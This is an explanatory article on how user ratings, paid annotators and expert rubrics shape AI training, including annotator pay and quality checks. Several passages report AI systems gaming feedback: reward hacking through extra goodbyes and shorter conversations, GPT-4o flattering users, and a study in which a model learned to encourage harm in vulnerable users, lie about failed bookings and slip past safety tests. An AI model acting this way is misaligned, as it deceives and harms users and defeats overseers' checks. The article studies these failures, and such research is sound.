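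The extra goodbyes are reward hacking, but they can't explain much of the 28% rise in hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. Even if those extra replies received hearts at twice the usual rate, total hearts would rise by only about 2%.

Shorter conversations could explain more of the increase. The test measured hearts per prompt, which rises if users give the same number of hearts but send fewer prompts. Suppose 100 conversations of ten prompts each produce one heart in total, a rate of 0.1%. If the assistant wraps up each conversation after eight prompts and the total is still one heart, the rate rises by 25% to 0.125%, even though no user is happier. Counting hearts per conversation or per user would show whether this happened.

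The researchers controlled the problem by keeping the weight on hearts low. As a better fix for future work, they suggest rewarding a likely heart only when the helpfulness score is high. Training would then reward a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not at the start.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a related problem in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

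The update combined several changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, the results of OpenAI's automated behaviour tests looked good, and the small share of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process.

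OpenAI went with the numbers despite the testers' unease. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a weak check on this change because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of their interests would likely pass.

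OpenAI's explanation is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen even if each change looks harmless. Suppose the primary reward scores the probing answer about the quarrel 0.6 higher than the flattering one, while a reward based on thumbs scores the flattering answer 1.0 higher. If the thumbs reward gets 15% of the weight, the combined gap in favour of flattery is

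0.85 × (−0.6) + 0.15 × 1.0 = −0.36

The gap was −0.6 before the change. Suppose two other changes each move it by the same 0.24. The last column gives the share of flattering answers at the training formula's optimum, with β = 0.2 and both answers equally likely at the start.

| Changes (invented example) | Gap in favour of flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.60 | 5% |
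| Thumbs reward only | −0.36 | 14% |
| Thumbs reward and one other change | −0.12 | 35% |
| All three | +0.12 | 65% |

If a team tested each change separately, the probing answer would win 86% of the time in every test. With all three changes together, the assistant flatters the user in most cases. The first change adds 9 percentage points to the rate of flattery and the third adds about 30, although each change moves the gap by the same amount.

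OpenAI's explanation of ChatGPT's sycophancy is more cautious than the common account, which blames thumbs ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, says that each change in the update may have played a part, and describes the user ratings as "likely amplifying" the shift. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's shorter notice from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs reward while keeping everything else the same, which would settle whether the ratings caused the shift.

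OpenAI has since said that it will let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and that it will test for sycophancy before release.

### How do people rate flattery in experiments?

Thumbs ratings could have pushed GPT-4o towards flattery only if people, on average, rate flattering answers higher. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 2,405 people across three experiments, including the live-chat study of real quarrels. Participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% to 15% higher. In two of the experiments, they also said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

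However, the alternative to approval in these experiments was rather harsh. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They didn't include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral answers as quiet approval. The result therefore shows that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not that they prefer flattery to a fair assessment.

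Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one and a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. The chatbots were unlabeled and appeared in random order. When asked which one they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% of people picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate study of 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot got higher ratings than the neutral one for emotional support, but not detectably higher ratings for practical advice or new perspectives.

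People discussing personal problems can prefer a flattering chatbot to a neutral one. But 45% of people chose one of the other two chatbots over the flattering one, and a reward model trained on everyone's choices would hide that minority's preference.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, got a different result with less personal tasks. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy first, two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one with its default behaviour. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. In the other, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the default.

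The default model was already quite agreeable, which may be why more flattery didn't raise its ratings. It took the user's side on 71.7% of questions in a survey of opinions about language research, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the most sycophantic one. The versions differed more when a simulated user repeatedly disputed their answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Each version had only about 50 participants per study, so the studies could easily have missed small differences in ratings. Still, a developer who trained on those ratings would push the model away from the most accurate version, even without rewarding flattery itself.

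*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) suggests that people can notice flattery. In one experiment, participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher on a sycophancy questionnaire than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference by the standards of psychology. Ordinary flattery is probably harder to spot than the deliberate kind, and crowdworkers missed much of the endorsement in GPT-5.6's answers. But the result suggests that developers lose some information by asking users only whether they liked an answer, because some users could also say whether it had agreed with them too readily.

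Distrusting an AI's answer may not keep it from influencing people. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, some participants believed that an answer came from an AI and others believed it came from a person. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the answer lower, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much.

### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

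The experiments so far compare average ratings. A model that can tell users apart may learn to treat them differently, and then the average is a poor measure of how it treats any one group.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. They began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, using a method similar to DPO that works with single good or bad examples instead of pairs. They set up four kinds of conversation:

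- a user discusses a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, as if with a therapist
- a user asks for help booking a ticket, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it
- a user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking
- a user asks about a political issue on which they clearly have a view

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, told users that failed bookings had gone through, and agreed with extreme political views.

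In the more important experiment, which used the therapy conversations, as few as 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, while the other 98% rewarded good advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and continued to advise everyone else properly. It could distinguish the two groups by their background descriptions, which suggested a gullible or dependent person in the first group and an independent person in the second. The result also held when the descriptions didn't say that a user was gullible.

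The majority's ratings don't protect the minority when a model can treat the two groups differently. Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of users like good advice and 2% like answers that encourage harmful behaviour, and that each user gives +1 for the kind of answer they like and −1 for the other kind. A model that gives everyone good advice scores 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, and one that encourages harmful behaviour in everyone scores −0.96. But a model that gives each group what it likes scores 1. The gain from 0.96 to 1 is small, but nothing in the ratings discourages it, because the 98% never see what the model tells the others and so can't mark it down.

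Standard safety tests mostly failed to detect the change. After training with 2% of users vulnerable, the model's sycophancy and toxicity scores were indistinguishable from those before training, presumably because the tests didn't contain the cues that set off the bad behaviour. The obvious remedies were unreliable too. Mixing in existing safety data improved the test scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking at all.

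These experiments can show that a reward of this kind is enough to produce targeted manipulation in a safety-trained model, without anyone intending it. The researchers found a similar rise in harmful behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. A simulation can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, or how easily a model could recognise them. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm. They describe the smoking scenario as unrealistic, because its users had a good experience after taking the harmful advice and then gave better ratings. The simulated ratings were also the main source of reward, whereas Meta and OpenAI combine user ratings with other rewards that may limit such behaviour.

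Williams, Carroll and colleagues didn't run a test with real people because it would have required giving vulnerable users a model that might learn to harm them. They also point out that, although paid annotators can reward agreeable answers too, a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But a user's messages, and any memory of earlier chats, may reveal exactly what that user wants to hear.

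### What do Claude's users approve of?

Ratings from real users can provide some of the evidence that simulation lacks. Sharma and colleagues measured how often conversations with Claude had the potential to disempower the user. They counted conversations that could leave the user with false beliefs, or in which the user was handing moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. Examples include the assistant confirming a user's belief that neighbours are spying on them, declaring a partner "toxic", and writing romantic messages for the user to send word for word.

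Another Claude model graded each relevant conversation for severity. Serious cases were rare in the main sample of 1.5 million conversations, all from one week in December 2025. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. The same was true for delegated moral judgements and for delegated decisions.

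People may like being agreed with, but there are other possible explanations. A thumbs-up applies to the whole conversation, so a user may have been rating the assistant's warmth or patience over fifty messages. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Topic is a less likely explanation, because the same pattern appeared within different topics.

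Some users may also have good reason to want a direct answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their finding could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone who asks an assistant to choose between two reasonable options and gets a clear choice hasn't necessarily lost anything.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Some users said they immediately regretted sending a message the assistant wrote. Conversations with signs of regrettable actions or moral judgements got far fewer thumbs-up than average, though this is partly true by definition, since an expression of regret was one of the signs. But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs got more thumbs-up than average. A user who regrets a text message knows that something went wrong, so ratings can expose that kind of harm. A user who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks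 the assistant has helped them see the truth, so ratings will tend to reward the harm.

How much users' approval of disempowering replies affects the model depends on what else goes into the reward. In another experiment, the researchers tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 test conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups. Disempowering answers became neither much more nor much less common among those selected as the groups grew. This is better than raw user ratings would suggest, but a reward model that neither favours nor penalises such answers won't correct the problem.

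Some of the grading in this experiment was debatable. In one example, a parent asks whether to give in to a toddler who is screaming because the television is off. Both answers advise the parent to keep it off and suggest similar things to say. The grader classed the first as disempowering because it gives firm instructions, and the second as acceptable, partly because it adds that the parent knows the child best. The reward model preferred the first answer. The researchers note that the grader sometimes rated answers with identical advice differently because of such phrases, and that the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

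### Could longer-term signals help?

User approval does expose real failures. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback in the two days after launch helped reveal the GPT-4o problem. The people who regretted sending Claude's messages had information that no annotator could have had when the message was written. In all these cases, the useful feedback came after users had seen what the answer led to. One apparent remedy is to replace quick reactions with slower ones, and OpenAI said after the rollback that it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

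The simplest long-term signal is whether people come back. Han and colleagues found it hard to use because returning isn't closely tied to any particular reply. If someone sends 200 messages and then leaves for good, the developer has one label for all 200 replies, and the person may have left for an unrelated reason, such as finishing their thesis.

A short-term signal is still short-term even if it correlates with a long-term one. In Meta's data, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of a new user's messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active one to two weeks later. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. But hearts are so rare that ten points is a huge change. The aggressive version raised the heart rate by only 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, which the data can't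 establish, a rise of that size would increase the odds by roughly 0.02%.

A more basic objection is that people may come back because of the flattery. Participants' answers about future use in Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest this.

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is the best available evidence on what happens over time. They assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot kept rating their conversations as more helpful than people with the other chatbots did. They also felt better understood from the start, and this advantage over the neutral group grew. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. A developer who measured user satisfaction after three weeks would still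 have chosen the sycophantic chatbot.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they didn't spend less time with others. The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure only as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. The study also lasted only three weeks, which is short compared with how long people use these products.

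Still, it suggests that what developers ask about may matter more than how long they wait. Someone who discussed a quarrel with a friend could get a message a month later asking whether they had made up. Few people would answer, many would find the question intrusive, and a single reply would be weak evidence of which of the assistant's sentences had helped. The replies would therefore be a poor reward for training on individual answers. They could work much better as a test before launch, where a developer only needs to compare averages between two versions of a model. A difference as large as the one in the trial, about a fifth of a standard deviation, would take roughly 400 respondents per version to detect reliably.

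## What do paid annotators contribute, and how do pay and instructions shape it?

Developers pay annotators to do work that few users will do, such as checking an answer's dates, comparing it line by line with another answer and writing down why one is better. Lambert points to Nvidia's HelpSteer series as the largest recent public collection of such judgements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia built one of the datasets in the series. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part, and the dataset contains 40,476 pairs of answers with a judgement on each.

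### From contract to label

A developer usually buys annotation from a vendor that recruits and manages the annotators. In Lambert's example of a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. The two sides first agree on written instructions, then use the early batches to clear up misunderstandings, so the developer throws away more of the early data than the later data. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. That doesn't always happen, and Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never reached a finished model.

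Nvidia took its prompts from user logs. It chose general and scientific requests from WildChat by topic and complexity, and took coding and non-English requests from ShareGPT. Two models from a pool of 17 answered each request. The vendor Scale AI supplied annotators for the general, scientific and coding tasks, and another vendor, Translated, supplied those for 13 languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for scientific questions and work experience as a software engineer for coding questions.

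Developers can also pay annotators to cover rare cases. For example, a developer could order a thousand judgements on bugs in an unusual programming language.

The instructions required annotators to rate each of two answers for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and to explain the helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words. Annotators then compared the two answers and gave a reason in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts but could not use AI.

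The instructions also settled trade-offs that annotators might otherwise have settled differently. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The first answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the second names England but gets the date and city right. Annotators had to prefer the first because the user had asked who won. If two answers seemed equally good, annotators had to slightly prefer the shorter one.

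A written standard can also leave gaps in the data. Annotators had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and one example of a request to skip was a question about what to do when feeling depressed or suicidal. They also had to skip unsafe requests, even in fiction, so the dataset is least useful for some of the requests where a bad answer would do the most harm.

The vendor may have influenced the labels too. Scale AI's annotators mostly rated one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often rated the two answers as nearly tied. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained people to give stronger judgements, or that the non-English requests were easier and the answers to them differed less.

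The data was clearly useful for training. Nvidia's best reward model scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, roughly ten points above the best earlier results.

### What happens to disagreement?

Three to five people independently judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Nvidia discarded a pair if anyone judged neither answer valid. Otherwise it kept the three scores that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even these differed by more than 2. The researchers reason that such a large gap suggests an overly subjective task or annotators who missed something important.

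The effect of this rule depends on how many people judged the pair. Suppose negative scores favor the flattering answer about the quarrel and positive scores favor the probing one. If three annotators give −2, +1 and +2, the lowest and highest scores differ by 4 and Nvidia discards the pair. If five annotators give −2, −2, +1, +2 and +2, Nvidia keeps the last three, which average about +1.7, and rounds this to +2. The final label doesn't show that two of the five people preferred the flattering answer.

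If "differed" means the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores, the rule can never remove a pair that five people have scored, because at least three of them must favour the same answer and scores on one side of the scale differ by at most 2. A pair scored at random by five people would therefore always pass the filter, while a pair scored at random by three people would pass about 28% of the time.

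Discarding outlying scores makes sense when there is a right answer and someone missed it, as with Euro 2024, but it makes much less sense for the quarrel.

The filter also makes agreement look higher than it was. HelpSteer3's annotators have an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but Nvidia calculated this after filtering. Its predecessor, HelpSteer2, scored 0.88 after similar filtering. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.39 for HelpSteer2 after restoring the disagreements Nvidia had removed. The two HelpSteer2 figures use slightly different kinds of labels, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

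Zhang and colleagues also studied why annotators disagreed. Annotators had clearly conflicting preferences on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of 10,000 pairs. The researchers read samples of these conflicting pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
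|---|---|---|
| The request was unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

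The researchers agreed only moderately about what caused the disagreements, so the percentages are rough. Still, errors in the answers are involved in at most a quarter of them, and length alone in far more. HelpSteer3's rule for ties settles some of these disputes in advance, so annotators agree partly because they followed the rule. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that users want shorter answers.

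Reward models tend to miss these divisions. On MultiPref, a leading public reward model, Skywork, gave the answer it scored higher an 84% chance of being preferred, on average, when annotators agreed on a winner, and a 76% chance when most annotators had called the pair a tie. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on every annotator's label and had it predict a range of rewards for each answer, which made it better at telling divisive pairs from the rest.

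The rating format also affects annotators' judgments. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate course judge 720 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, both by rating each answer from 1 to 5 and by choosing between the two. Annotators agreed with each other about as much in both formats, but on different pairs. Their choices matched the ones implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time.

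Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on task design than on the items. Some of the mismatch may just be annotators answering inconsistently, though. Asking the same people to repeat the same format would show how much.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Paid annotators have agreed to rate answers carefully, an obligation users don't have, but they don't need the answers as users do. An annotator who judges 40 pairs of answers in an afternoon could save a lot of time by skimming, and the developer couldn't tell from a label whether the annotator had skimmed.

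Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The employer (the principal) wants careful work, but only the annotator (the agent) knows how careful the work was, so the employer has to base pay on checks that are sometimes wrong.

Suppose an employer hides ten test questions with known answers among the ordinary ones, and pays a bonus to anyone who gets at least eight right. If an annotator gets each question right with probability p, the chance of passing is

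45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The three terms are the chances of getting exactly eight, nine and ten right. The table also shows what happens with a hundred questions and the same 80% pass mark.

| Annotator's accuracy | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | almost never |
| 80% | 68% | 56% |
| 85% | 82% | 93% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 99% | almost always |

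If the employer bases the bonus on ten questions, it pays one in six annotators who are only 60% accurate and refuses 7% of those who are 90% accurate. Using a hundred questions almost eliminates both mistakes.

But longer tests can reduce the incentive to do excellent work. If the bonus is $20, improving from 90% to 95% accuracy raises an annotator's expected bonus by $1.17 on the short test and by about two cents on the long one. An annotator who knows the pass mark can aim a little above it and skip the extra effort. The employer could raise the mark to 90 out of 100, but a 90%-accurate annotator would then fail about 42% of the time.

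Paying for each correct test answer avoids this particular problem. At $2 per correct answer on the short test and 20 cents on the long one, the same improvement earns $1 on either test.

### Which checks reveal careless work?

In Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *How Humans Help LLMs*, an annotator considers each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses, much like the inattentive users in Cai and Li's model. The paper compares two ways of estimating η. An expert can judge some of the same pairs, or the employer can show the annotator some pairs twice. The chances of a match are

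P(matches the expert) = ½ + ½ × c × η

P(matches own earlier answer) = ½ + ½ × (1 − δ) × η

Here c is high when careful annotators and the expert strongly prefer the same answers, and δ is the chance that someone guesses even when trying to be careful.

Suppose the pairs are close calls, where 60% of careful people prefer the same answer and the expert picks that answer 60% of the time. Then c is only 0.04. A careful annotator matches the expert 52% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs matches 51.6% of the time. No realistic number of checks would tell them apart. With repeated pairs and δ at 0.1, the careful annotator matches their own earlier answers 95% of the time and the one who guesses does so 86% of the time, a difference that is much easier to detect.

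The researchers estimated how many pairs an expert would have to check in four real datasets. In three of them, the expert would have to check 100 to 500 pairs per annotator to reduce the error to a reasonable level, even on optimistic assumptions. For an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that could mean checking hundreds every week. An employer who can afford this might as well pay the expert to do the labelling. Repeated pairs generally needed fewer checks.

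Repeating items works well for detecting annotators who guess, but poorly for detecting those who follow a lazy rule. An annotator who always picks the longer answer, or who asks a chatbot that always gives the same verdict, will be perfectly consistent without reading anything.

The paper also proves that when annotators can choose any level of effort, even the best pass-or-fail bonus leaves the employer worse off than if it could see effort directly. That loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. If pay instead rises steadily with the share of checks passed, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the best rate possible. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss by a little more than half with the bonus and by three quarters with steadily rising pay.

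Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study test questions like those in the example, which the industry calls golden questions. They argue that a good one has a clear answer, so a wrong response indicates carelessness rather than taste, and looks like an ordinary item, so annotators don't save their effort for it. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred of them.

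Researchers used a reward model to find questions that could check annotators' accuracy without looking like checks. They chose the response pairs on which the model was most certain. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice on the most certain tenth of pairs matched the human label more than 90% of the time. They then tested the disguised checks on 90 annotators from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and compared them with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". The disguised checks separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than the obvious checks did.

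Easy questions can catch annotators who aren't reading, but not those who answer easy pairs properly and guess on hard ones. Choosing the questions with a reward model also risks penalising annotators for correct answers when the model is confidently wrong. The researchers suggest having experts review the questions first.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen signs that crowdworkers were using AI. The true share of affected projects is probably higher, since researchers with more experience reported such signs more often. The paper also cites earlier estimates that roughly a third of crowdworkers use AI for writing tasks.

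The most common warning signs were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work, neither of which is proof. Only five of the 44 had used automatic detectors, which are also unreliable. More than half removed the suspect answers, but six kept at least some of them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

These figures cover written answers, so they don't show how often annotators use AI to choose between two answers. Annotators are probably most tempted to use it when a task requires written reasons, as HelpSteer3 did. Written reasons make labels easier to check, but they also give annotators more work that a chatbot could do for them.

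An annotator who copies a chatbot's verdict turns human feedback into AI feedback without the developer knowing. If many annotators use the same chatbot, their labels will agree closely, and most quality checks will treat that agreement as a good sign.

Employers have some defences against annotators using AI. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, researchers banned AI, blocked known AI browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text. They also put three attention checks in every 30 posts and excluded the work of anyone who failed two. They acknowledge that no protocol can fully prevent AI use.

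A statistical approach is to look for information that a chatbot couldn't have supplied. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts peer prediction, a family of methods that score people by how their answers relate to other people's. If two annotators agree in ways that a language model's answers don't predict, they have probably both looked at the item. The method needs no known right answers, and it detected low-effort cheating in tests on real datasets. How it should treat someone who uses AI to help them think is less clear, and the researchers leave that for future work.

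### Pay and working conditions

Wang and colleagues report the vendors' own descriptions of the job, which are reassuring. Scale AI says it aims for fair and competitive pay and has a hotline for anonymous concerns, and Translated says its active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage.

In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union Communications Workers of America lists low wages, unpaid training, waiting for work, time pressure and unclear evaluation standards among the problems of US data workers. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports on underpaid Kenyan workers who are organising through the Data Labelers Association. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes similar conditions. The union and the association have an interest in publicising complaints, and vendors have an interest in playing them down.

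*You Could Be Next*, Josh Dzieza's 2026 investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, shows what even better-paid annotation work can be like. Katya (a pseudonym) had lost work in content marketing to AI when she found a job through Mercor, a company that sells training data. She had to install monitoring software and never learned whose model she was training. After two days the project stopped without warning, and a supervisor later announced that it was over.

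Dzieza reports that the annotator's next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract. The job was to evaluate chatbot conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She worked until she had to sleep because she worried that this project would vanish too.

Conditions like these probably affect the labels, although these accounts don't measure how much. Exhausted annotators read less carefully, and those who don't understand the standard can't apply it, even with a well-designed bonus.

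Paying by the item adds a direct incentive to hurry. Suppose a comparison pays $2 and takes six minutes to do properly. An annotator who takes the full six minutes earns $20 an hour, and one who takes three earns $40 an hour. If hurrying lowers their accuracy from 90% to 80%, their chance of passing the ten-question test falls from 93% to 68%. Someone who expects months of work might slow down to avoid losing it, but someone who has just seen a project disappear after two days has less reason to. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, though employers may then impose time limits or monitoring to make sure people are working.

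### When careful annotators are misled

Annotators who are attentive and consistent and never use a chatbot can still prefer an answer for bad reasons. Lambert lists length, formatting, opening words and sycophancy among the things that commonly sway annotators. Sycophancy is harder to correct than the others because few developers think to mention it in their instructions.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied which features of an answer predict people's choices in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to the results. It predicted people's choices correctly 71% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

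Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. People also favored truthfulness and several other good qualities, and no single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

In that dataset, the crowdworkers who chatted with the model also chose between its answers, so the "user's beliefs" were their own, or ones they were pretending to hold. The result is therefore weaker evidence about annotators who judge a stranger's conversation.

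A second experiment used independent judges to compare replies to 266 common misconceptions. For each misconception, a model wrote two replies to someone who believed it. One corrected and explained the mistake, while the other agreed as persuasively as possible. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Because the judges had no beliefs of their own at stake, their mistakes came from persuasion rather than flattery.

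Sycophancy in the models of that time had causes besides annotators' preferences. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which then made some kinds of sycophancy worse. When the researchers instead used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of several answers, two of the three kinds they measured became less common. The reward model had learned from AI judgements as well as human ones, so not all of its faults can be traced to crowdworkers.

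The study is from 2023, and both models and annotation have changed a lot since, but later work still finds similar weaknesses. Crowdworkers missed much of the endorsement in GPT-5.6's answers, and Anthropic's newer reward model did little to discourage disempowering answers. Letting annotators search the web, as Nvidia did, should help them with factual misconceptions but not with quarrels.

### From ratings to rubrics

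Dzieza reports that AI companies grew worried that models trained on such ratings sounded clever but were too unreliable to be really useful. Software was an exception, since a computer can check whether a program works by running it. For other professional tasks, companies have paid billions of dollars for experts to write down what good work looks like.

The result is usually a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A counsellor might write one for the quarrel that gives 2 points for acknowledging the user's anger and 3 for asking how the friend saw it, and subtracts 3 for declaring the friend at fault. The flattering answer would score −1 and the probing one 5. A preference label applies to just two answers, but a person or another model can use the rubric to score any answer to that request. But an assistant could learn to earn the 3 points by adding a token question about the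 friend to an otherwise flattering answer.

Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing rubrics to designing the bar exam that lawyers have to pass. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors use detailed rubrics to grade work such as financial memos and legal briefs, that 80% of them are in the United States, and that they have no set hours. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among those who do this kind of work.

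Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each a day, but pay varies widely. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count by the job board AITraining.jobs, listed advertised rates of $300 an hour on the best-paying platform for law, medicine and finance and $24 on the worst-paying one. These rates are for jobs open to US residents, and contractors may earn less once they count unpaid time.

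At $300 an hour, a ten-minute comparison costs $50. A developer can justify that for a rubric it will use thousands of times, or for a question that a cheaper annotator would get wrong, but hardly for deciding which of two cover letters reads better.

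## When do domain experts judge differently from crowdworkers and users?

Advertised rates for experts reach $300 an hour, which is worth paying only if crowdworkers would often have chosen differently. MultiPref, one of the datasets in which annotators often disagreed, can be used to check this. It contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened domain experts judged each comparison on the same five-point scale.

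*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines comparisons judged by two crowdworkers and two domain experts. The experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, so any tie-breaking rule would have decided about half of the experts' verdicts. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these, and on another 14.4% one group chose a winner while the other called a tie.

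The 9.2% figure depends a lot on how Jha handled the splits. Across all 10,461 comparisons, the share with opposite winners is 2.5% if every split counts as a tie and 29.8% under a rule that favours the first answer.

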